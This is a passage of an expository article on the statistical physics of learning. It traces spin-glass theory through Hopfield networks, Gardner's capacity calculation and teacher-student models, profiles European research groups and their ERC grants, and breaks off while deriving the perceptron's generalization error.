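# The statistical physics of learning in Europe: teacher-student models, the groups that study them, and their relation to AI safety

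## How the theory of spin glasses became a theory of learning

The statistical physics of learning is a branch of theoretical physics that studies neural networks, the programs behind today's artificial intelligence, with methods that physicists first developed for disordered magnets called spin glasses. Spin glasses have almost no practical use, but the mathematics that explains them also applies to many other systems in which large numbers of variables are subject to random, conflicting constraints, including neural networks during training. Physicists in the United States, Israel, Britain, Germany, France and Italy worked out the basic results between 1982 and the early 1990s. Much of the work now takes place in Lausanne, Paris, Milan, Rome and Trieste.

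### Networks and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. It is made of simple units, each of which takes a list of numbers x₁, …, x_d, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The perceptron, one of the oldest examples, is a single unit that outputs only the sign of the sum, +1 or −1. Its weights define a flat surface that divides the space of possible inputs in two, and the output indicates which side an input is on. Larger networks arrange their units in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

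Training is the search for good weights, using examples that pair inputs with the right outputs, such as photographs with labels. A program compares the network's outputs with the right ones and changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. A low error on the training examples proves little by itself, because a network with enough weights can memorise them. The important measure is the generalization error, which is the probability, or average size, of the trained network's error on new data.

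### Spin glasses and Parisi's solution

Each atom in a magnet has a small magnetic moment, called its spin. In the simplest models, the Ising models, each spin points either up (+1) or down (−1). In iron, neighbouring spins have a lower energy when they point the same way, so at low temperature most of them line up. A single number, the average of all the spins, then describes the state of the whole magnet. Physicists call this average an order parameter, which means one of the few numbers that summarise the state of a very large system.

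Around 1970 experimenters were studying alloys in which a few magnetic atoms sit at random places in a noble metal. *50 years of spin glass theory* (Sherrington and Kirkpatrick, 2025) recounts that the atoms' spins froze at low temperature in directions that formed no regular pattern. The force between two such atoms changes sign with the distance between them, so some pairs favour alignment and others favour opposition. If, among three atoms A, B and C, the pairs AB and BC favour alignment while AC favours opposition, no arrangement of the three spins satisfies every pair. Physicists call this conflict frustration, and it occurs throughout a spin glass.

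The energy of an arrangement of N spins is

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where the sum runs over pairs, sᵢ is the direction of spin i, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ is a random number, positive for pairs that favour alignment and negative for the rest. There are 2ᴺ arrangements. If one imagines each of them as a place on a map and its energy as the height of the ground there, the result is an energy landscape. The landscape of iron has two deep valleys, all up and all down. That of a spin glass has a huge number of valleys at many different heights, and a cooling system tends to get stuck in one of them long before it reaches the lowest.

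The average spin is useless as an order parameter here because ups and downs cancel. In 1975, Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson instead used the overlap between two copies of the same magnet with identical couplings, q = (1/N) Σ sᵢ sᵢ′, where s and s′ are the spin arrangements in the two copies. The overlap is zero if the spins keep flipping and positive if each spin has frozen into a preferred direction, however irregular the pattern. Edwards and Anderson also introduced the replica method, a non-rigorous way to average over the random couplings by working with several copies at once.

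David Sherrington, then in London, wanted to check their approximations on a model he expected to solve exactly, in which every spin interacts with every other. He and Scott Kirkpatrick of IBM published the model the same year. Their calculation gave a negative entropy at absolute zero, which is impossible because entropy in such a model is the logarithm of a number of arrangements, and there is always at least one. The energy in Kirkpatrick's simulations also differed from the calculated value. In 1978 Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless traced the error to a seemingly harmless assumption called replica symmetry, which says that every pair of copies has the same overlap.

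Giorgio Parisi, in Rome, dropped that assumption in 1979. His scheme sorts the copies into groups, the groups into subgroups, and so on without end, and lets the overlap between two copies depend on how closely they are related. The order parameter becomes a function q(x), with x between 0 and 1. The scheme gave the right entropy and an energy close to the simulated value. Parisi did not explain what the function meant until 1983. Below its transition temperature, the magnet has very many distinct equilibrium states instead of one or two, and q(x) describes how similar two randomly chosen states are likely to be. Mathematicians needed two more decades to prove the resulting formula, a proof that Sherrington and Kirkpatrick credit above all to Michel Talagrand.

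Parisi's algebra was hard to trust and harder to picture. Marc Mézard in Paris, with Parisi and Miguel Virasoro in Rome, recovered the same answer in the mid-1980s without replicas, by what they called the cavity method. Take a system of N spins and add one more. The newcomer feels the sum of many small influences from the others. Within a single valley of the landscape these influences are almost independent, so their sum follows a bell curve and the behaviour of the new spin follows from a short calculation. But the new spin is in no way special. Its statistics must match those of the old ones, and that requirement gives equations for the order parameters. (With many valleys, one also has to track how the newcomer shifts their relative weight.)

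Their 1987 book, *Spin Glass Theory and Beyond*, applied this reasoning to the travelling salesman problem, the optimal pairing of points and neural networks. Kirkpatrick and two colleagues at IBM had already published a related method, simulated annealing, in 1983. It lays out computer chips by treating the length of the wiring as an energy and slowly "cooling" the design. In each of these problems, physicists treat the quantity to minimise as the energy and the random data as the couplings. They also study typical instances, meaning what happens with probability near one when the data come from a stated random source, whereas theorists in computer science had mostly studied the worst possible instance.

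### Memory as an energy function

John Hopfield, an American physicist at Caltech and Bell Laboratories, brought the translation to neural networks. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) describes a network of N neurons, each either on or off, in which any neuron can act on any other. At random moments, a neuron adds up the weighted signals it receives and switches on if the sum is above a threshold (usually zero) or off if it is below. To store a set of patterns, Hopfield set the weight between two neurons by a rule that goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb. The rule adds one to the weight for every pattern in which the two neurons have the same state and subtracts one for every pattern in which they differ.

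Hopfield then wrote down an energy,

E = −½ Σ Tᵢⱼ Vᵢ Vⱼ,

with Tᵢⱼ for the weights and Vᵢ for the state of neuron i, 1 or 0. When neuron i changes its state by ΔVᵢ, the energy changes by −ΔVᵢ multiplied by the summed signal that the neuron receives. A neuron switches on only when that sum is positive and off only when it is negative, so, provided that the weights are symmetric (Tᵢⱼ = Tⱼᵢ), no update can raise the energy. The network runs downhill until it reaches the bottom of a valley, and Hebb's rule puts valleys at the stored patterns. A damaged or partial pattern is a starting point on the slope above the complete one. In simulations with 30 neurons and 5 stored patterns, about 85 per cent of random starting states ended in a stored memory and another 10 per cent in stable states of no obvious meaning.

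Hopfield cited earlier work on similar networks by Shun-ichi Amari in Japan and by William Little and Gordon Shaw in the United States, among others. Mézard called Hopfield's network a "conceptual breakthrough" in *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Its energy function attracted physicists because it is the energy of an Ising magnet, as Hopfield pointed out, and with random weights it is the energy of a spin glass. Patterns drawn at random give random weights, and physicists already had a theory of spin glasses.

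Three Israeli physicists, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky, applied the theory of spin glasses to Hopfield's network from 1985. In their analysis, recalling one memory resembles the alignment of spins in iron, while the other stored memories together act as a random disturbance like the one Sherrington and Kirkpatrick had studied. When the network stores too many memories, this disturbance removes the energy valleys at the stored patterns and leaves only spin-glass valleys that correspond to none of them. For large networks the limit is about 0.14 patterns per neuron, close to the 0.15 that Hopfield had found in simulations.

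### Gardner's change of question

Hebb's rule is only one way to set the weights, and the Jerusalem calculation did not show how well the best possible weights would do. Elizabeth Gardner, a physicist in Edinburgh, found a way to answer this without specifying a learning rule. She fixed the patterns and treated the weights as the variables, whereas in Hopfield's model the weights stay fixed while the neurons change. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (Mézard, 1989), a tribute written after her death in 1988, describes this as a spin-glass problem in which the weights behave like spins and the patterns supply the random, frustrating interactions between them.

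Her calculation begins with a simplification. A network holds a pattern if each neuron, on receiving the rest of the pattern, produces its own part of it. If nothing forces the weights to be symmetric, the conditions for different neurons involve different weights, and the network falls apart into separate perceptrons. It is enough to study one of them, with d weights and n patterns. Pattern k consists of an input xₖ and a desired output yₖ = ±1, both random, and the perceptron stores it if yₖ (w·xₖ) > 0, where w·xₖ is the weighted sum. Only the direction of w matters, so one can take w to be a point on a sphere. Each pattern then slices the sphere through its centre and throws away one half. The Gardner volume is the fraction of the sphere that survives all the cuts:

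V = ∫ dP(w) Θ(y₁ w·x₁) Θ(y₂ w·x₂) … Θ(yₙ w·xₙ),

where dP(w) spreads probability evenly over the sphere and Θ equals 1 for a positive argument and 0 otherwise.

This fraction is exponentially small in d, and rare sets of patterns that are unusually easy to store would dominate its average. Gardner therefore used replicas to average its logarithm in the high-dimensional limit, where n and d go to infinity while their ratio α = n/d, the sample ratio, stays fixed. The order parameter is the overlap between two weight vectors picked at random from the region that stores all the patterns. With few patterns, the region is wide and the overlap is small. As α grows, the region shrinks and the overlap rises, reaching 1 at α = 2, where the region vanishes. A perceptron with continuous weights can therefore store up to two random patterns per weight, about fourteen times as many as Hebb's rule achieves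 in Hopfield's network.

In 1965 the American engineer Thomas Cover showed by counting that, of the 2ⁿ ways to label n points in general position, a perceptron with d weights can produce 2 Σ C(n−1, k), where k runs from 0 to d−1 and C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n−1. At n = 2d this is half of all labellings. For large d, almost every labelling is possible below that point and almost none above it. Gardner's method gave the same threshold by an independent route. It also handled problems that are hard to treat by counting: correlated patterns, storage with a safety margin, and the smallest number of errors when perfect storage is impossible, which she studied with Bernard Derrida of Paris. The mathematicians Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved her formula in 2003.

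Mézard's tribute rederived the result by the cavity method, adding first one new pattern and then one new weight. The derivation showed that replica symmetry here means that different weights are only weakly correlated across the surviving region, as are the margins by which different patterns are stored. This is a safe assumption for continuous weights on a sphere. The surviving region is then convex, so it has no separate pieces or holes, and simple learning algorithms reach it.

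If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the problem is much harder, because the candidates are the 2ᵈ corners of a cube and the surviving ones need not lie near each other. Gardner and Derrida had obtained a capacity of 4/π, about 1.27, from the replica-symmetric calculation, and knew that it could not be right. Information theory rules it out, because d binary weights hold d bits and n random labels contain n bits, so α = n/d cannot exceed 1.

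Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, solved the problem with a single step of Parisi's scheme. In their solution, the capacity is the point where the entropy, the logarithm of the number of surviving corners, falls to zero, at α ≈ 0.83. They supported this result with a rough geometrical estimate that needs no replicas. The cube's corners all lie on Gardner's sphere. If the surviving region were independent of their positions, it would contain about one corner on average when V has fallen to 2⁻ᵈ, which happens at α ≈ 0.85 by Gardner's formula. Two points in the region then typically have an overlap of only about 0.5, so the last binary solutions vanish while the region is still wide. The earlier calculation overestimated the capacity because it placed it where the overlap reaches 1.

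Krauth and Mézard wrote only that their solution might be exact, and simulations of small systems, at 0.75 ± 0.05, were barely compatible with it. Mathematicians came close to a proof only decades later. Jian Ding and Nike Sun proved in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018) that storage succeeds with positive probability below the predicted value, and Huang (2024) proved in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* that it fails above that value. Each theorem relied on a numerical condition that nobody had fully verified. Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, presents a verification of both conditions, using computer arithmetic that tracks every rounding error, and places the predicted value between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. If others confirm this work, the proof is complete. The agreement is encouraging for replica calculations, because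 the two conditional bounds meet at the number the physicists predicted, in a case where their own first attempt had failed. The result still covers only a single unit with random data.

### From storing patterns to learning a rule

A perceptron that has stored random labels has learned nothing that would help with a new input. To study generalization, physicists had to put a rule into the data. The simplest way is to use a second perceptron with fixed weights, the teacher, to label random inputs. The first perceptron, the student, is then trained on these examples to recover the rule. This teacher-student model has no capacity limit, because the teacher's own weights fit any number of examples. Instead, the distance between student and teacher shrinks as α grows.

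Gardner and Derrida considered such a case in "Three unfinished works on the optimal storage capacity of networks" (1989). Earlier studies had used randomly defined rules, but in "Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule" (1989), the Hungarian physicist Géza Györgyi and the Israeli physicist Naftali Tishby trained a perceptron on noisy examples from a reference perceptron. They also examined how some randomness in the training could improve generalization. Györgyi then found that, as the number of examples grows, a student perceptron with binary weights can go abruptly from learning the rule partially to learning it perfectly.

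In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) turned these separate calculations into something like a general theory of the learning curve, which is the generalization error as a function of the number of examples. For the error to fall substantially, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to the number of weights. If the weights vary continuously and the units respond smoothly, the error eventually declines as an inverse power of the number of examples. Networks without that smoothness can behave differently and may jump from poor to perfect generalization when they can represent the rule exactly. For rules that the network cannot represent, the simpler approximations generally failed, and the landscape could break up into deep valleys with high barriers between them, as in a true spin glass.

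By then researchers in several countries were working on the subject. Manfred Opper and Wolfgang Kinzel worked on it in Giessen. Opper and Sigurd Diederich had found a learning rule for Gardner's storage problem, and in 1991 Opper and the American computer scientist David Haussler calculated the best generalization that any method could achieve on the perceptron. Israeli and American theorists met at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, where Hopfield held a post. In 1995 David Saad, in Britain, and Sara Solla described how small two-layer networks learn when each example appears only once. Andreas Engel in Germany and Christian Van den Broeck in Belgium wrote the standard textbook, *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* (2001). French and Italian physicists had developed much of the method and calculated the binary capacity, but they contributed a smaller share of the early theory of generalization.

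### Constraint satisfaction and the return to networks

Interest dropped in the later 1990s, partly because neural networks themselves went out of fashion. Training a network with several layers meant minimising an error function with many local minima, with no guarantee about the outcome, while a newer method, the support vector machine, had a single optimum that a standard program could find. Its theory came from statistics and gave guarantees for any distribution of data, whereas the physicists offered exact learning curves for artificial data. Physicists did analyse support vector machines with replicas, but few practitioners needed the results. The physicists' calculations also worked only for a perceptron or for two layers with a handful of hidden units, and Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, still judged that replica computations fall short for deep networks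 in general. Some physicists moved to the study of real brains, which Brunel, Monasson and colleagues (2023) survey in *From the Statistical Physics of Disordered Systems to Neuroscience*.

Others moved to constraint satisfaction, which did more than any other topic to keep the French and Italian groups connected. The model problem, 3-SAT, asks whether N true-or-false variables can satisfy M clauses at once. Each clause lists three variables with a value for each, and requires at least one of them to take its listed value. If the clauses are random and N is large, the answer depends only on the ratio M/N. Below about 4.27 the clauses can almost always be satisfied together, and above it they almost never can. Kirkpatrick and the computer scientist Bart Selman drew attention to this threshold in 1994 with methods from physics, and Rémi Monasson in Paris and Riccardo Zecchina in Italy soon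 applied replicas to it. The problem closely resembles the binary perceptron, where a large set of two-valued variables must also meet many random constraints, and the ratio of constraints to variables determines whether it can. Parisi (2023) still listed 3-SAT and neural networks together among the topics related to his own work.

In 2002 Mézard, Parisi and Zecchina published a cavity calculation for random 3-SAT and an algorithm derived from it. They found that somewhat below the threshold, the solutions split into a great number of separate clusters, as the states of a spin glass do. Ordinary search has difficulty there because it fixes some variables in agreement with one cluster and others in agreement with another, and ends up with a combination that belongs to none.

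Their algorithm, survey propagation, works with clusters of solutions instead of single solutions. For each clause and each of its three variables, it computes a number between 0 and 1. This number estimates the fraction of clusters in which the clause's other two variables are both stuck at the wrong value, so that this variable alone must satisfy the clause. The algorithm updates each number using those that the other two variables receive from their other clauses, and repeats this until the numbers stop changing. It then fixes the variable with the strongest preference for one value, simplifies the formula and starts again. Once all the numbers are zero, an ordinary search can find values for the remaining variables. The method solved random formulas with a hundred thousand variables or more, close to the threshold, where the programs of the time mostly failed. It turned a theory of magnets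 into a working tool for computer science, using the same cavity reasoning that Mézard had applied to Gardner's volume in 1989.

Researchers also applied message passing to learning. Krauth and Mézard had ended their paper with a cautious hope that somebody might find a practical algorithm for binary weights. In 2006 Alfredo Braunstein and Zecchina found one. They trained a binary perceptron by passing messages between weights and examples, much as survey propagation passes them between variables and clauses. In 2009 the Stanford statisticians David Donoho and Andrea Montanari, with Arian Maleki, introduced approximate message passing, a related but simpler algorithm for problems in which every variable interacts with every other. A few simple equations describe its performance in the high-dimensional limit, and Gabrié and colleagues point out that they contain the same quantities as the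 replica calculation. By about 2012 physicists in Paris and elsewhere were using such algorithms to reconstruct signals from few measurements and to find communities in networks of contacts.

That was also the year in which a deep neural network from Toronto won the ImageNet image recognition competition by a wide margin, and neural networks came back into fashion. The network had about 60 million weights and had trained on 1.2 million photographs. It also recognised photographs it had never seen, which capacity alone could not explain. Gardner's calculation covers only a single perceptron, but it shows that with so few examples per weight a perceptron can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Fitting the training data therefore gives no reason to expect a network to be right about new data.

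## The groups in Lausanne, Paris, Milan, Rome and Trieste, and their European grants

In the decade after 2012, many of the French and Italian physicists in this field turned to learning, some for the second time. Their groups in the five cities can reasonably be treated as one network because a large share of the members have been each other's doctoral students or postdocs, usually in Paris or Rome. The groups have no common institute, budget or director.

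| Place | Leading members | Since | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lausanne, EPFL | Lenka Zdeborová (Statistical Physics of Computation Laboratory) | 2020 | Limits of learning and inference, message passing, attention layers |
| Lausanne, EPFL | Florent Krzakala (IdePHICS laboratory) | 2020 | High-dimensional statistics, learning in two-layer networks, signal processing |
| Lausanne, EPFL, and Johns Hopkins University, Baltimore | Matthieu Wyart (Physics of Complex Systems Laboratory) | 2015 | Hierarchical structure in data, glasses |
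| Paris, École normale supérieure (ENS) | Giulio Biroli, Bruno Loureiro, Marylou Gabrié; Marc Mézard until 2022 | Biroli 2018, Loureiro 2022 | Disordered systems, generative models, feature learning |
| Milan, Bocconi University | Riccardo Zecchina, Marc Mézard, Carlo Lucibello, Enrico Malatesta, Luca Saglietti, Carlo Baldassi | 2017 | Learning algorithms, geometry of the space of solutions, structure of data |
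| Rome, Sapienza University | Giorgio Parisi, Federico Ricci-Tersenghi, Francesco Zamponi, Adriano Barra, Elena Agliari | Parisi 1992 | Spin glasses, optimisation, associative memory |
| Trieste, SISSA | Sebastian Goldt | 2020 | Learning from structured data, neuroscience |
| Trieste, ICTP | Jean Barbier | by 2022 | Information theory, computational hardness of learning |

### Paris and Lausanne

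Until 2020 the network was centred in and around Paris. Mézard directed ENS, a small and highly selective university, from 2012. Zdeborová worked at the Institute of Theoretical Physics in Saclay, south of the city, and so did Biroli until 2018. Krzakala taught in Paris.

Zdeborová, a Czech physicist, earned a joint doctorate in Paris and Prague in 2008, with Mézard supervising the Paris side. She then spent two years at Los Alamos and ten as a researcher for CNRS, the French national research centre, according to EPFL's *Lenka Zdeborová*. Krzakala earned a doctorate at Orsay, near Saclay, in 2002 and then did a postdoc at Sapienza, Parisi's university. By 2007 Krzakala, Zdeborová and Ricci-Tersenghi were publishing together on the clusters of solutions in random constraint satisfaction problems.

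Zdeborová and Krzakala both moved to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in 2020. They run separate laboratories, his partly in electrical engineering, but the groups overlap. Yatin Dandi and Yizhou Xu are listed as doctoral students on both Zdeborová's page and EPFL's *Florent Krzakala*. The groups are small by the standards of experimental physics. EPFL's *Members*, the staff list of Zdeborová's laboratory, has two research scientists and nine doctoral students, counting Dandi and Xu as guests. One of the scientists, Lorenzo Bardone, came to Lausanne after a doctorate with Goldt in Trieste.

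Wyart had come to EPFL five years earlier from New York University, with a background in glasses and granular materials. His doctorate at Saclay was partly about electronic markets, and Wyart (2018) lists its two advisers as Mézard and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a physicist who also runs an investment firm. Part of the group has since left Europe. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026), a study of how networks learn data generated by a random grammar, lists Wyart's affiliations as Johns Hopkins in Baltimore first and EPFL second. Daniel Korchinski was still in Lausanne, while Alessandro Favero, who finished his doctorate under Wyart in 2025, had gone to Cambridge. EPFL's page *Matthieu Wyart* names former doctoral students but no current ones. The group has looser ties to the Italian groups than its neighbours do, though EPFL's *Theory of deep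 learning* lists talks in Trieste and Rome in 2023.

In Paris, Biroli became a professor at ENS in 2018 after sixteen years at Saclay, according to the Prairie Institute's *BIROLI Giulio*. His subjects include machine learning and theoretical ecology. He finds common features in these seemingly unrelated fields, including motion in very high-dimensional spaces and slow, glass-like behaviour in which a system gets stuck.

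Loureiro's Cambridge thesis applied a duality from string theory to disordered quantum systems, according to AMLD's *Bruno Loureiro*. He then worked as a postdoc in Saclay and in Krzakala's laboratory in Lausanne. CNRS brought him back to Paris through a call for three international recruits in artificial intelligence, described in its *Choose France*, and placed him in the computer science department of ENS. Gabrié, who did her doctorate with Krzakala and Zdeborová, is now an assistant professor in the ENS physics laboratory, where she develops generative models for sampling problems in physics, according to the University of Chicago. Antoine Maillard, another former member of Krzakala's group, is at the computer science institute INRIA. In March 2026 Maillard and Loureiro ran a week of courses on statistical physics and machine learning for Paris students.

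Paris therefore lost its three best-known figures in this field between 2020 and 2022. Researchers trained by two of them have filled part of the gap. École Normale Supérieure is still hiring and has advertised one or two postdoctoral posts, starting in autumn 2026, on the theory of diffusion models, which are behind most image generators.

### Milan, Rome and Trieste

Zecchina moved in 2017 to a chair in machine learning at Bocconi, a private university in Milan known for economics rather than physics. He had taken his doctorate in Turin, led ICTP's statistical physics group in Trieste from 1997, and then returned to Turin. He also mentions long stays at Microsoft Research and at Paris-Sud, where Mézard was then a research director. In 2016 the American Physical Society awarded its Onsager Prize jointly to Mézard, Parisi and Zecchina.

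Mézard joined Zecchina in 2022, in a new department of computing sciences. He is particularly interested in how the structure of data affects learning and generalization, according to his Bocconi staff page, *Marc Mezard*. Among the younger members, Baldassi and Saglietti worked with Zecchina in Turin, and Saglietti then joined Zdeborová and Krzakala before returning to Italy. Lucibello wrote his thesis at Sapienza in 2015 under Parisi and Ricci-Tersenghi, according to Bocconi University. Malatesta trained at Milan's public university.

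The Rome group is by far the oldest, and learning is only one of its subjects. Parisi, who won a Nobel Prize in 2021, has been at Sapienza since 1992. Ricci-Tersenghi works on optimisation and inference, and often studies the same questions about hard problems as the Lausanne groups. Zamponi took his doctorate in Rome, spent many years as a CNRS researcher at ENS working mainly on glasses, and returned as a professor. Barra and Agliari are mathematical physicists who work mostly on associative memory. Their tradition goes back to Francesco Guerra, a Rome physicist who proved an inequality that was essential to proving Parisi's formula.

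Trieste has two small institutions in this field, the graduate school SISSA and ICTP, UNESCO's international centre for theoretical physics. Goldt was a postdoc with Krzakala and Zdeborová in Paris before he joined SISSA's new data science group in 2020. Barbier took his doctorate with Krzakala and now belongs to ICTP's section for quantitative life sciences, which is unusual for a theorist of neural networks but common for statistical physicists. Bologna may become a sixth centre. Gabriele Sicuro, once in Krzakala's group, teaches there, as does Francesco Camilli, whom ICTP names as a co-author of its recent theory of deep networks.

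Regular meetings keep people in touch after they move. Krzakala organises recurring schools at Cargèse in Corsica and Les Houches in the Alps. Since 2024 he has also organised an annual meeting in Lausanne on the theory of neural networks. Loureiro, Sicuro and Stefano Sarao Mannelli, a former doctoral student of Zdeborová, ran a workshop in Paris in 2023 on the dynamics of learning.

### Where former members work

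Krzakala's website lists the current jobs of 33 former members of his group. Of these, 22 work at universities or public research institutes, including Harvard and institutions in Havana and Beijing. Eleven work for companies, including three at the chip maker Nvidia, one at Google and one at Google DeepMind. Another, Julien Launay, runs Adaptive ML, a start-up that adapts language models for businesses. The others' employers include the loudspeaker maker Sonos and the London trading firm G-Research. None of the 33 works at an organisation devoted to AI safety.

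The list covers one laboratory and gives employers, not projects, so someone listed at Google DeepMind could be doing safety research. But this laboratory trained Goldt, Barbier, Loureiro, Gabrié and Saglietti, and if people often moved from this field into safety organisations, at least a few of its former members would probably have done so. The usual next step is another academic post in the same field.

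Sarao Mannelli comes closest to an exception. He worked on his doctorate with Zdeborová at Saclay from 2017 to 2020, spent four years in Oxford and London with the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe, and became an assistant professor at Chalmers University in Gothenburg in 2024. In January 2026 he won £969,811 from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI and funds research on its risks. Sarao Mannelli (2026) describes the project as a theory of what makes machine-learning systems misbehave towards particular groups of people. The grant is comparable to a large part of a European starting grant and comes from a budget for alignment research, but its subject is bias, which he was already studying with solvable models.

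### The European grants

Most of the large individual grants in the network come from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research. Its budget for 2021 to 2027 is more than 16 billion euros, and an independent Scientific Council governs it, according to an ERC press release (2026). The ERC has three main schemes for single researchers, each normally lasting five years. The usual maximum is 1.5 million euros for a Starting Grant, 2 million for a mid-career Consolidator Grant and 2.5 million for an Advanced Grant, with supplements for costs such as equipment or a move to Europe.

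Members of the network have held at least ten:

- Giorgio Parisi, Advanced Grant CRIPHERASY (2009 call): phase transitions in disordered systems.
- Riccardo Zecchina, Advanced Grant OPTINF (2011 to 2015): algorithms for optimisation and inference from the theory of disordered systems.
- Giulio Biroli, Consolidator Grant (2011): the glass transition.
- Florent Krzakala, Starting Grant SPARCS (2012 call): the reconstruction of signals from few measurements.
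- Giorgio Parisi, Advanced Grant LoTGlasSy (2015 call): glasses at low temperature.
- Lenka Zdeborová, Starting Grant SMiLe (2016 call): deep neural networks as spin glasses.
- Francesco Zamponi, Consolidator Grant GlassUniversality (2016 call): the unusual properties that glasses share at low temperature.
- Jean Barbier, Starting Grant CHORAL (2021 call, five years): the data needed to learn good representations, with and without limits on computing time.
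- Sebastian Goldt, Starting Grant beyond2 (2024 call, 1.5 million euros over five years): what networks learn from correlations among three or more variables.
- Lenka Zdeborová, Advanced Grant (2024 call, awarded in June 2025): attention layers and other networks that process sequences.

SMiLe had deep learning as its main subject, unlike the first five grants. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, Zdeborová proposed to build a model of a multilayer network that learns features from data, solve it with the replica and cavity methods, and use the solution to derive new training algorithms. The two later Starting Grants address the simplifications that made such solutions possible. Barbier objected to networks whose weights are random or whose layers are far too wide or too narrow, according to the CORDIS entry for CHORAL. Goldt wanted to drop the assumption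 that the inputs follow a bell curve, which rules out most of the structure in real images and text, according to the proposal summary on CORDIS. Zdeborová's second grant studies the central component of today's language models.

An ERC grant can follow its holder to a new employer. Zdeborová won SMiLe while working for CNRS in France, but CORDIS now gives its host's address as Lausanne. CHORAL has a Paris address because ICTP is legally part of UNESCO, whose headquarters are there.

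In the most recent rounds, none of the Swiss, French or Italian winners in the European Research Council's *ERC Advanced Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators* (2026) leads one of these groups, and none of the Swiss or French winners in its *ERC Starting Grants 2026 List of Principal Investigators* (2026) belongs to one. Loureiro has built a group with French funding instead. He received one million euros for 2022 to 2027 with his CNRS recruitment, and in 2025 the French national research agency chose his project on the theory of feature learning. Biroli has also been a principal investigator in a collaboration on glasses funded by the Simons Foundation, an American charity.

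### How the ERC chooses

A researcher applying for an ERC grant chooses the question, as the council does not set topics. The applicant also finds a university or institute willing to act as host and names the panel of scientists that should judge the proposal. The only criterion is scientific excellence. The panel first reads a short version of each proposal together with the applicant's record, and rejects most applicants at this stage. For the rest, it has outside specialists review the full versions, interviews the applicants and ranks the proposals. The ERC funds proposals in rank order until the money runs out.

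The ERC received almost five thousand proposals for Starting Grants in 2026 and funded 8.8 per cent of them, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *ERC Starting Grant* (2026). The European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants* (2026) reports that the 421 winners will receive 705 million euros in total. That is about 1.7 million each.

The ERC has eleven panels for physics and engineering, and the statistical physics of learning does not fit neatly into any of them. Physicists sit on some, mathematicians on one and computer scientists on another. In the Advanced Grants announced in June 2026, Hugo Duminil-Copin's project on the mathematics of statistical physics went through the mathematics panel, while Francis Bach, a machine learning theorist in Paris, won his grant through computer science. A physicist who studies neural networks has to decide which of these groups to persuade. Physicists may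 wonder whether the work is still physics, and computer scientists may ask what a solvable model has to do with the systems people use. The summaries of CHORAL and beyond2 both answer the second question at length.

The procedure favours people with a strong individual record and a question that specialists will recognise as deep. It suits this field because the questions are precise and the work needs money for salaries more than for laboratories. Barbier hoped to hire at least four postdocs with his grant, he said in ICTP's *A great opportunity for advanced research in machine learning*. The network also trains new researchers through such posts, and Goldt, Loureiro and Saglietti all held one.

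The ERC does not exclude work on AI safety, but such work could be at a disadvantage because panels have no reason to favour a proposal for its urgency to governments or companies. In 2026 the computer science panel gave Starting Grants to Michael Hahn in Saarbrücken for the foundations of reliable reasoning in language models and to Vincent Fortuin in Nuremberg for reliable AI trained on small amounts of data. Both titles put reliability first, though neither is about safety in the narrow sense. The physicists were equally free to propose such work, so the subjects of their grants are good evidence of their own priorities, although applicants facing such odds also write what they expect a panel to like.

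### Why Switzerland pays for the second Lausanne grant

Zdeborová won her 2025 grant in the ERC's competition, but Switzerland funds it. The ERC is part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, which countries outside the EU can join as associates if they pay into it. Switzerland was an associate under the previous programme, which funded SMiLe. In 2021 Switzerland broke off talks with the EU on a general treaty. The EU then treated it as a non-associated country, so researchers could no longer hold new ERC grants at Swiss universities.

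Relations improved, and the 2024 call for Advanced Grants was the first since then to admit Swiss hosts. The ERC's panels judged the Swiss proposals together with the others, but because Switzerland was not yet an associate when the applicants submitted them, the Swiss State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation pays the Swiss winners, according to NCCR MARVEL's *Lenka Zdeborová among the winners of the ERC Advanced Grant* (2025).

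In the next round, the European Research Council's *ERC Starting Grants 2025 List of Principal Investigators selected for funding* (2025) warned that winners in Switzerland could receive EU money only if the association agreement was in force when they signed their grant agreements. If the association agreement was not about to be signed, they could take the project to an institution in a member or associated state. The EU and Switzerland signed the agreement in November 2025, with effect from the start of that year, so the common European budget again pays for grants in Switzerland from the 2025 calls onwards.

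## The teacher-student model and how it is solved

Most groups in these five cities start from a version of the same model. In the simplest version, teacher and student are both perceptrons. Each input x is a list of d independent random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher has fixed weights w* and gives every input the label y = sign(w*·x). The student receives n = αd inputs with their labels, but not w*, and has to find weights w for which sign(w·x) also gives the right label on new inputs from the same distribution.

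Only the directions of the two weight vectors matter. The overlap

R = w·w* / (|w| |w*|)

is the cosine of the angle θ between student and teacher. It is 1 when the student has found the rule and 0 when it has learned nothing.

The word "teacher" has another meaning in knowledge distillation, an engineering technique in which developers train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. There the teacher is the large network, a product in its own right. It makes mistakes on the real task, and developers can query it as often as they like, usually for probabilities as well as labels. The physicists' teacher only produces data. Its labels are correct by definition, unless the model adds noise to them, and it neither chooses the examples nor adapts them to the student.

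### From an angle to an error rate

Student and teacher disagree about a new input when w·x and w*·x have opposite signs. Both sums depend only on the part of x that lies in the plane containing w and w*. Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so this part of x is equally likely to point anywhere in the plane. Now draw two lines in the plane, one at right angles to w and one at right angles to w*. They cross at the angle θ, and the two labels differ exactly when x falls into one of the two opposite wedges of angle θ between them. The wedges take up 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so the generalization error is

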